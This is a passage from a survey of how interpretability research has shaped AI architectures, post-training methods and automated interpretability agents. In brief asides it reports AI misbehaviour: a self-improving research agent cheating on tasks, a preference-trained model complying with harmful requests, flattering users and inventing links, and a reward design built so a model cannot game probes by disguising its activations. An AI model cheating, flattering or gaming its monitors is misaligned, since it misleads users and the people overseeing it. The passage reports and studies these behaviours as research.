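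In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 into a longer chain of multiplications and convolutions (weighted sums over the preceding text). They chose between designs by testing them on harder versions of the recall tasks. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right item 97% of the time and H3 less than 1%. On ordinary text, Hyena roughly matched a transformer of about 355 million parameters while using 20% less training compute.

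### Why passing the recall test was not enough

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that designs such as H3 and Hyena still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They then looked at which tokens the models got wrong. Only 6.4% of tokens completed an uncommon pair that had already appeared in the same text, but these tokens accounted for an average of 82% of the gap. On such tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

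The earlier test was too easy because models had to recall only one item per sequence, always at the same position, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues proved that Hyena and similar models need wider vectors to perform these recalls as the text gets longer, whereas attention does not. Adding small amounts of attention where token pairs repeated closed 97.4% of the performance gap with attention.

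None of this required reading activations, since sorting a model's errors by token type and scoring it on a recall task are both black-box methods. Interpretability had given the researchers a reason to think that recall was important, but it did not show that their test of recall was poor.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, adapted the approach to screen new designs. They used six tasks: three forms of recall, selective copying, memorising fixed pairs, and compressing a sequence into one vector. The compression task came from an interpretability finding that early layers often gather information from several tokens in one place. Each test model had only two blocks and took minutes to train. The researchers tested 21 architectures this way, and also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters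 to see whether the small tests predicted performance at scale.

Successive versions of Hyena that scored better on the small tasks also tended to have lower perplexity as large models. The relationship was noisier between different families of architecture. Screening designs on small tasks is therefore a partial answer to the objection that a good result in a small model may not carry over to a large one, and it is more reliable for refining a known design than for judging an unfamiliar one. The best new designs mixed layer types and had up to 20% lower perplexity than the alternatives for the same compute.

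Newer designs soon overtook H3 and Hyena. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, the main remaining limitation of H3 and Hyena was that they applied the same update rule to every token. Mamba and later designs let the update depend on the input. The practice of combining many recurrent layers with a few attention layers has lasted longer. Raschka, in *Gated attention*, describes Qwen3.5 as having three recurrent layers for each attention layer. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that three of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention, which also has a fixed-size memory. Poli, Thomas and colleagues had found in 2024 that a one-quarter share of attention worked best, but this doesn't show that either company got the ratio from them, since either could have found it by trying several.

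### Whether H3 needed the finding

Associative recall is much older than the study of induction heads. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the task, and Arora and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1969. Someone could have tested state-space models on associative recall without knowing how transformers perform it.

A search that used no findings about induction heads had already found a similar component. *Primer*, by So, Mańke and colleagues, appeared in September 2021, before Anthropic had published anything on induction heads. It used an evolutionary algorithm to make random changes to the program that defines a transformer and keep the versions with the lowest perplexity after a fixed amount of training. Most of the gain came from two changes, one of which was a short convolution that mixes each query, key and value with those of the two tokens before it. Applied to the keys,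 this convolution can do the same job as smeared keys. The short memory in H3 is also a short convolution.

The search evaluated about 25,000 programs, averaging 1.1 hours each. At 500 million parameters, the resulting model needed about a quarter of the compute to match an established transformer. But the search did not show why the convolution helped, so it gave no particular reason to try one in a state-space model. An explanation is easier to apply to a different kind of network, and the finding about induction heads probably provided one. It may have saved the designers of H3 months of work, or they may have reached the same layer through older work on recall.

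### Attention sinks and gated attention

The second case concerns attention heads, whose weights have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads therefore put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called it an attention sink.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found a simple change that nearly eliminates it. Most of the team worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token:

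gated output = output × σ(xW)

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate can reduce a head's output to almost nothing when the head has nothing useful to add. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using a similar number of extra parameters for more attention heads only lowered perplexity to 5.95. Smaller models with the gate also trained successfully at a learning rate at which ungated ones failed. When the researchers extended models to texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 59 on a long-context benchmark and the ungated one scored 32.

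As the paper presents it, the work began because several recent architectures contained gates and nobody had measured how much the gates themselves contributed. The team compared 30 variants by their scores, and then used the attention sink to help explain why the best one worked. The design was not presented as a cure for a fault that researchers had already seen inside the model.

The explanation is also incomplete. One variant had a gate that could never go below 0.5, which left 45% of attention on the first token. It still achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate adding a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

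The gate would very likely have reached large models without the study of attention sinks, because gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s. Interpretability may have had more influence on an earlier version of the gate. Bondarenko and colleagues gated attention in 2023 to remove extreme activations, which make it hard to store a model's numbers at lower precision. Qiu and colleagues call this the work closest to their own.

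Several models released in 2026 use the gate. Raschka lists Qwen3.5, which has it in its 15 full attention layers, and Arcee's Trinity Large, which has it in all 60 attention layers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 196 billion parameters, describes a version with one gate per head and cites the Qwen paper. Gated attention is therefore more widely adopted than H3, although it owes less to interpretability.

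### Designs found by AI search

People did the interpretability work in both of these cases. AI systems have contributed to design mainly by proposing changes and keeping the ones that score well.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over computer programs. Language models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for more edits. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one operation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The speedup came from changing how the computation ran on the hardware, which required no information about what the network represented.

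Other systems search over architectures. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, in which AI agents repeatedly propose a form of linear attention, write the code, train a model and analyse the result. In 1,773 experiments, ASI-Arch found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues count as state of the art. The best improved on an existing design, DeltaNet, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does. Their summary of the process does not mention reading activations.

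Such a search still depends on earlier explanations. According to *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), linear attention designs differ mainly in what their fixed-size state stores, how they update it and how they read from it. People had identified these as the important choices before AI agents began to vary them. Interpretability can also provide the tests used to score candidate designs. Poli, Thomas and colleagues expected their small tasks to make automated architecture design faster, since a search that could reject a bad candidate in minutes could try many more.

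AIDE², which Weco AI published in July 2026, uses an outer loop to rewrite a research agent's code and select the versions that do better research. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days the rewritten agent beat one that experts had tuned by hand for two years. This compares calendar time, not cost. The outer loop scored the agent on a measure the agent couldn't see, and The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the agent's rate of cheating on tasks fell from 63% to 34%. Both accounts attribute the progress to rewriting and scoring, and neither mentions model internals. If they are right, a black-box check improved the agent's research and reduced its cheating.

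### Failures and fair comparisons

We can't estimate how often a finding about model internals leads to a better design, because we have only two successes and no record of the failures. A researcher who spends months on a circuit and gets no design idea from it is unlikely to publish that fact, so we hear about H3 but not about the findings that produced no design ideas. Automated searches do record their failures, so anyone can compare their successes with the resources used for all the attempts. In ASI-Arch, 105 of 1,773 experiments, about 6%, produced a design that its makers counted as a success.

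Published papers may also overstate how much a diagnosis guided the design. A paper that moves from a diagnosis to a design is more persuasive than one in which the researchers tried many layers and noticed afterwards that the best one was good at recall. Papers could understate the influence too, since researchers who have read about attention sinks may be quicker to try a gate even if their paper presents it as one option among 30.

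A fair comparison would give two teams the same starting architecture and compute, but let only one examine activations. Running it with human researchers would be expensive, and both teams would already know about published findings such as induction heads. AI agents would make the comparison cheaper to repeat, but they have been trained on the same literature. The test would therefore have to use a new kind of network whose internals nobody has yet described.

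## Experiments that train or edit models using their internals

H3 and gated attention involved changing an architecture and then training new models from scratch. Interpretability tools can also be used to change what an existing architecture learns from its training data, or to edit a model that has already been trained. Most of this work concerns post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

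The results are easier to judge when compared with those of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) that uses the same amount of compute. It also helps to distinguish adding a capability from redirecting one that the model already had, because an AI that can only redirect its existing capabilities will eventually stop improving.

### What a single text teaches

In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which describes a way to split a training step into readable parts. The paper's example is a text in which someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time.

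The method gives a score to each feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE):

score = average over tokens of [activation × (direction · gradient)]

The gradient here is for the activations at each token instead of the weights. The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Suppose that activations have only two entries, that the arithmetic direction is (1, 0) and that the pirate direction is (0, 1). With invented numbers for three tokens, the calculation looks like this:

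| Token | Gradient | Arithmetic activation | Arithmetic product | Pirate activation | Pirate product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr" | (0, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 5 | −3.0 |
| "be" | (−0.1, −0.3) | 1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.6 |
| "4" | (−0.5, 0) | 4 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | −0.7 | | −1.2 |

A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training on this text will tend to strengthen it. In this case, the model would learn more pirate speech than arithmetic from the text. Goodfire's real list also contained features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with either.

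The scores are approximations that hold only for small changes, and Goodfire considers the method somewhat hacky. A feature that is inactive on a text scores zero even if training is about to activate it. The scores also describe activations, whereas training changes weights.

The aim is to choose which of these lessons the model learns. A developer could write "stop talking like a pirate", and the system would find the features with matching labels and block the associated changes. Goodfire also imagines putting automated interpretability inside the training process, with a language model that watches every training example and decides, according to written principles, what the trained model should learn from it. Goodfire expects this to make learning more efficient, because a sentence of feedback contains far more information than a single reward number, but the essay gives no measurements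 of the gain. Goodfire also acknowledges that ordinary methods could solve the pirate problem, for example by generating the same arithmetic solutions in plain English.

### Why deleting the unwanted direction fails

The obvious way to refuse a lesson is to remove its direction d from each gradient g:

new g = g − (g · d)d

At "Arr", this changes the gradient from (0, −0.6) to (0, 0), and the model in this two-entry example seems to learn nothing from the word. But real activations have thousands of entries, and many directions can help produce the same word. If a feature for sailors' stories makes "Arr" even slightly more likely, the gradient still has a small component along that feature's direction. Every pirate text pushes the model along that direction, so after enough of them the model uses it to talk like a pirate.

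A better approach is to remove the model's reason for learning the trait. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from Goodfire, explain this with a standard result about training with rewards. If π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward, the best possible outcome of training is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

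where β controls how closely the model has to stay to its original behaviour. Suppose that β is 1, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and pirate speech accidentally earns another 1. If the original model was equally likely to give a correct answer in plain English and in pirate speech, the trained model will prefer the pirate version by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Subtracting the accidental reward makes the two versions equally likely again, while correct answers keep their advantage over wrong ones.

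This subtraction is called reward shaping, and the score to subtract can come from a probe or an SAE feature. Developers can also steer the model towards pirate speech during training and stop steering afterwards. Because the steered model already talks like a pirate, it learns little from the pirate speech in the data. Inoculation prompting does the same with words, by adding "talk like a pirate" to the training prompts and leaving it out later. It doesn't use the model's internals, which makes it a useful black-box comparison. Data filtering removes the offending words or examples.

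Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 in work with Anthropic. A persona vector is a steering direction for a trait, such as flattery, found in the usual way, by subtracting average activations. It can be used to steer a model during training and to help find training examples that would teach the trait. Goodfire later extended the search for training examples to other kinds of behaviour and to data on people's preferences.

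Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues also published in 2025, removes a concept from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without using it. This differs from deleting a direction from the gradient, because relying on the removed direction no longer lowers the loss. Casademunt and colleagues tried the method on models that give harmful answers to general questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task, and reported about a tenfold reduction in such answers. Both this method and steering with persona vectors prevent a model from learning something unintended along with the task, but neither adds a capability.

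To test four interventions, Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, unwanted traits by altering the responses to 5% of the prompts in two stages of training. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the model then did in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. All four interventions greatly reduced the planted traits, although filtering out individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. The black-box prompt was therefore competitive, at least when the researchers already knew which trait to name.

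### A probe as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score the answer to a mathematics problem almost for free. Scoring a long biography is expensive because someone has to check every name and date. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also from Goodfire, replaced most of that checking with probes. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters:

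1. Gemma answered about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted almost 5 million claims and checked them with web searches. It found that 23% were unsupported.
2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to locate claims in an answer and predict which ones Gemini would reject.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two further probes predicted whether Gemini would approve of the withdrawal or correction. That prediction was the main part of the reward, and Gemma itself judged whether the text was readable and specific.
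4. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text. The model in training couldn't raise its reward by disguising its own activations.

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims) than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model's answers on their own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The full result required the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes could select the best, but using one version reduced the benefit only slightly.

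A more informative baseline is the original Gemma with the same probes, inserting its own corrections. It produced about 31% fewer hallucinations without any further training. A large part of the headline figure therefore comes from running a fact-checking system alongside the model. A developer who released only the trained weights would get the 10% reduction.

The probes saved a lot of money during training. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had judged every correction with web searches. This comparison excludes the cost of having Gemini label the claims used to train the probes.

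When Gemma produced 256 corrections and rated each from 1 to 10, choosing by the probes also had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's own ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its written ratings.

Most side effects were small. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks changed by no more than about one point. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Inserting many corrections occasionally made the text degenerate.

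False alarms were a more serious problem. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it between 29% and 44% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This is unsurprising, because the training gave no reward for keeping a flagged claim. It affected about one true claim per answer. The 58% figure accounts for these losses, but it also depends on Gemini, which both supplied the training labels and graded the results.

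The main comparisons don't include a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way at equal cost. The researchers already had hundreds of thousands of graded corrections from Gemini. Fine-tuning Gemma on the good ones would have required no further judging and might have achieved part of the same improvement. The probes are still probably the better choice for this kind of reinforcement learning, because $3,818 would have paid for Gemini to judge only about three of the first 300 training steps.

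The experiment mostly redirected abilities that Gemma already had. With one attempt at each correction, Gemma fixed about 4% of the correctly flagged false claims before training and 17% after. A reward number doesn't contain facts such as the right date, so these corrections had to come from knowledge in the model's weights. Gemma learned to use that knowledge and to express uncertainty when it had no better answer.

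### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers often train a model on preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The two responses usually differ in several ways, so the model may learn something other than what the developers intended.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June 2026, describes a way to find these lessons before training. The company applied it to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the non-profit institute Ai2 had assembled for its Olmo models. Bhalla and colleagues ran each pair through Llama-3.1-8B, before any DPO, and used an SAE to record which features were active in each response. They grouped pairs with similar content and features that tended to occur together. For each combination, they calculated

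Δ = average difference inside the group − average difference outside it

where the difference is how much more often the features appear in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose that, among requests for crime fiction, features for refusal appear in 20% of preferred responses and 50% of rejected ones, a difference of −0.30. If the difference in the rest of the data is −0.02, then Δ = −0.28, and the researchers would expect the trained model to refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred responses may be longer and so contain more features of every kind.

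After training, they compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.9 for features across whole groups of responses and 0.58 for how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much effect.

Both sides of this comparison use the same SAE and prompts from the same dataset, so a high R² shows that the features moved as expected, but not that people would notice a change in behaviour. The researchers therefore checked some behaviours separately. They found many pairs in Dolci where the preferred response complied with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction. After DPO, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests on standard safety tests.

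The trained model also picked up behaviours that were harder to anticipate. It gave more links to resources on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented. It flattered users who sent it nonsense about physics, and it became enthusiastic about a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) points out that researchers knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody had defined the fish stories as a behaviour to monitor. Black-box tests have trouble catching such cases because someone has to think of the test first.

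Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. The researchers compared several interventions for harmful requests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of these requests without also making the models refuse harmless ones. It kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Both methods used the same preference data, so reward shaping's advantage over ordinary training came from a fair comparison. Inoculation prompting, which had worked on the planted traits, gave no consistent improvement here.

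The narrower behaviours were harder to reduce. The best interventions lowered the average rate of all four targeted behaviours, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the examples of fish stories didn't stop DPO from encouraging them, and the researchers then found a much larger group of such stories in the data for an earlier stage of training. Flattery was also hard to reduce because the method works by changing what the model learns from the data, and Dolci contained few clear examples of flattery outside physics.

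Reversing the sign in reward shaping strengthens a trait. The researchers used this to make a model more playful, which slightly reduced its accuracy. But Bhalla and colleagues expect such training to fail if the model almost never shows the behaviour at the start, unless the developers accept damage to its other abilities. This kind of post-training can therefore bring out a research skill that a model sometimes shows, but is unlikely to create one that the model lacks.

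Predicting the effects of data comes closer to replacing trial and error than the design cases did, because the forecast is ready before the training run. Since it can prevent a failed run, the forecast is more valuable when training is more expensive. A developer could also have a language model read the preference pairs and forecast their effects. Goodfire argues that a language model would have to guess what another model will learn, while features measure it directly. This argument for white-box methods is plausible, but Goodfire's announcement includes no side-by-side test of the two approaches.

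Access to training materials also determines who benefits. According to Ai2, the work required individual preference pairs, intermediate versions of the model and the full training recipe. A company has all of these for its own models, but outside researchers have them only for the few models that are fully open. Goodfire says it is not trying to create superintelligence through recursive self-improvement and presents its training methods as alignment research. The methods would work whatever the company's aims, and it is building data debugging into Silico, its platform for designing models.

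### Editing facts

The best-known early method for directly editing a trained model is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. To find where a model stored a fact, they scrambled the name of the fact's subject, restored the model's original activations one at a time, and noted which ones brought back the right answer. For facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had the largest effect.

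ROME treats a matrix W in such a block as a lookup table. The vector k represents the subject, and Wk is what the table returns for it. To make the table return a different vector v, one that leads the model to place the tower in Rome, the simplest edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, and any input at right angles to k produces the same output as before. The formula Meng and colleagues used also takes other subjects into account, to disturb them less.

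In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing located a fact was a very poor predictor of which layer was best to edit. Tracing therefore didn't explain why ROME's edits worked, although their success had seemed to show that finding a fact makes it possible to edit it. Replacing one fact at a time is also a slow way to improve a model, since developers can fine-tune it on many facts at once or let it search the web.

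### Steering a base model into reasoning

Much larger gains came from changing how a model reasons. A base model has learned only to continue text. A "thinking" model has had further training to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and it does much better at mathematics. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether that training adds new skills or teaches a model when to use the ones it has. They built a hybrid of the two models:

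1. They collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning from thinking models and used a very small SAE to sort them by function, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. Between 10 and 20 categories were enough.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the thinking model had. They also trained one general vector for features common to all the reasoning, such as writing in the first person.
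3. The base model then solved new problems. At each token, the thinking model's activations indicated which kind of reasoning should come next, and the system added the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. It tried several strengths and kept the token that the thinking model considered most likely.

The researchers trained the vectors separately because an SAE's own directions may not cause the behaviour. The base model's weights stayed fixed. The results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, were as follows:

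| Base model | Thinking model | Base score | Hybrid score | Thinking score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled Llama 8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled Qwen 14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled Qwen 32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

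The gap recovered is the hybrid's gain divided by the thinking model's gain. In the best case, the hybrid gained 21 points to the thinking model's 23, with steering on only 12% of the tokens. "Distilled" models learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger thinking model, while QwQ-32B learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Differences of a few points are weak evidence, since the same 32B base model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in another.

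On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the recovered share ranged from 0% to 82%. The larger Qwen models already scored above 90%, so the gap was only two to four points, and a few answers could change the recovered share a lot.

Further tests on the best pair make the result harder to interpret, because a general push towards the style of a thinking model had a larger effect than using the right vectors at the right time. With only the general vector, and no choice between kinds of reasoning, the hybrid scored 76.8%, which accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the specific vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. The right vectors at the right time therefore added about seven points, which supports the claim that timing matters.

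The thinking model also helped by choosing among the candidate tokens. These tests didn't remove that help, so some of the model's own ability may have entered the answers. In reply to a related worry, Venhoff and colleagues argue that about 15 vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems. That argument is convincing about the vectors, but it doesn't cover the thinking model's choices.

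Even so, an improvement from 63.4% to 84.4% would be difficult to explain if the base model couldn't check its work or change its approach. For QwQ-32B, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning probably came from using abilities that were already present. Llama's distilled version, by contrast, scored 52 points higher than the base model, and steering recovered less than two of those points. Imitating a stronger model may have given Llama new skills, or the steering vectors may have been poor. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less clean steering directions, but their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

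The hybrid doesn't save compute over fine-tuning, because it requires training the thinking model first and then running it beside the base model. The thinking model also scores higher on its own. The result is of practical interest because it suggests that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. If so, a more targeted method might teach the same thing with much less compute. An AI system could use such a method to quickly make better use of the skills already in its weights, but it would still need another way to acquire skills that the base model lacks.

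### Steering compared with simply asking

Steering has an even cheaper competitor than fine-tuning. Someone who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can add a direction to its activations, but can also ask it to mention the bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and two in one with 9 billion. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

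score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. This penalises a common fault of strong steering, where the model mentions the bridge but doesn't answer the question.

Prompting scored best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a single direction from labeled examples, came close. SAEs did worse than subtracting one average activation from another, one of the simplest ways to find a direction. They also weren't competitive at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

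An SAE's main attraction is that it needs no labels, but labels were cheap in AxBench. A language model wrote the 144 training examples needed for each concept at less than $0.00006 per example, or less than a cent per concept. An SAE therefore saves people very little when they already know which concept they want.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. The team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training data. Ordinary probes on the model's activations did better than probes that used SAE features. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

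Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend SAE features. They suspected that a language model had mislabeled many of the features in AxBench, so they relabeled them using the tags that people attach to their questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature that was active on posts tagged "baseball", and on few others, was labeled "baseball". For each site they kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks, and they chose a steering strength for each feature.

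With these labels, SAE steering in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices. A set of 100 random features with their old labels performed about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had found, so bad labels explain a good part of the original failure.

The comparison with fine-tuning is still uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, while the new SAE scores came from common topics that had matched well. Prompting also scored higher on these topics and stayed ahead of the SAEs, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for practical use. They describe it as controlled damage to the model and see SAEs mainly as research tools.

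AxBench also starts with a concept that someone can name, which favours prompting. An SAE revealed the fish stories in Dolci, which nobody would have thought to write a prompt or a test for. The cost of labels matters less when the hard part is knowing what to label.

SAE features can also be more precise than simple probes during training. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop Llama from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables, and measured the result by searching its answers for the relevant symbols. Filtering the training data with a simple probe for one habit also reduced the others, because the probe recognised decorative formatting in general. Using SAE features affected the other habits less, but it also reduced the intended habit less. An SAE may split bold text into several features for different contexts, so blocking one leaves the rest in place.

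## Experiments with AI agents that do interpretability research

Bad labels explained a good part of the poor results from SAE steering, and a single layer of a model can have hundreds of thousands of features. Labeling was therefore one of the first interpretability tasks researchers gave to language models. AI agents now also choose which features to study, design experiments and write up the results. Their usefulness depends on how often they are right, which is hard to measure.

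### From labels to experiments

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model:

1. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then saw only the explanation and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token.
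3. A program scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

More than 1,000 neurons, only about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most scores were low, and explanations by human contractors also scored poorly. GPT-4 had to work from the passages it was given and couldn't test a neuron on new ones. For example, if a neuron was active on "Paris" and "London", GPT-4 couldn't write a sentence about a village to see whether the neuron responded to that too.

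*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent from MIT that can run experiments to find out what neurons in image models detect. To test whether a neuron detects bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate pictures of people with and without them, compare the activations and revise its hypothesis. The researchers also tested MAIA on artificial neurons they had built to respond to chosen concepts, so they knew the right answers. MAIA's descriptions predicted neurons' behaviour about as well as human experts' descriptions did, but it still needed supervision, partly because it tended to confirm its first guess.

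*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) added a search for features worth testing. The system has a discovery loop and an explanation loop. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied it mainly to SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models.

The discovery loop starts with a request such as "find features for Spanish". It records every feature's activation on a set of prompts, groups prompts with similar activations, and uses a statistical test to find features that are much more active in one group than in the others. This produces many false leads. A language model judged only 6 of the 3,394 candidates for Semitic languages to be relevant. The search also works on individual neurons, without an SAE. In a small transformer trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that other researchers had linked to closing quotation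 marks. The search took less than two minutes, compared with about a day for their manual analysis.

The explanation loop starts with a one-shot label, written from the passages that activate the feature most. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 that shouldn't. It then runs the model on them and revises the label up to four times. One feature's original label mentioned only technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French on those subjects.

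The system chooses the best version by ranking all of them on seven measures and averaging the ranks. For three measures, a language model uses the label to judge which texts or tokens activate the feature. Another two rate how well the label matches the activating texts, and the last two measure how large and how statistically reliable the difference in activation is.

A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revisions competed with one original. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results for layer 17 show how often each version ranked first:

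| Version ranked first | Claude 4 Sonnet (60 features) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (200 features) | GPT-4o mini (100 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 20.5% | 34.0% |
| Revision 1 | 16.7% | 24.5% | 6.0% |
| Revision 2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| Revision 3 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| Revision 4 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 23.0% |

For Claude and Gemini, the win rates are close to the 20% per label expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than any single revision. The loop clearly improved some labels, such as the French one, but these win rates don't show that a typical revision was better than the original. A fairer comparison would let the system choose among five independent one-shot labels. This would also be cheaper, since the full loop with GPT-4o mini cost about $0.006 per feature, roughly 30 times as much as a single label.

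### Checking an explanation without an answer key

Any such comparison also depends on how the labels are scored. Delphi, a widely used labeling library from the research group EleutherAI, has two scoring methods. In detection, a language model reads a label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether highlighted tokens activate the feature.

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of a Gemma 2 model by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input when the feature mainly affected the model's next word. The rest were wrong or hard to read. Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test its hypotheses, steer the model and revise its labels. They compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers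 on 27 features:

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including a third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

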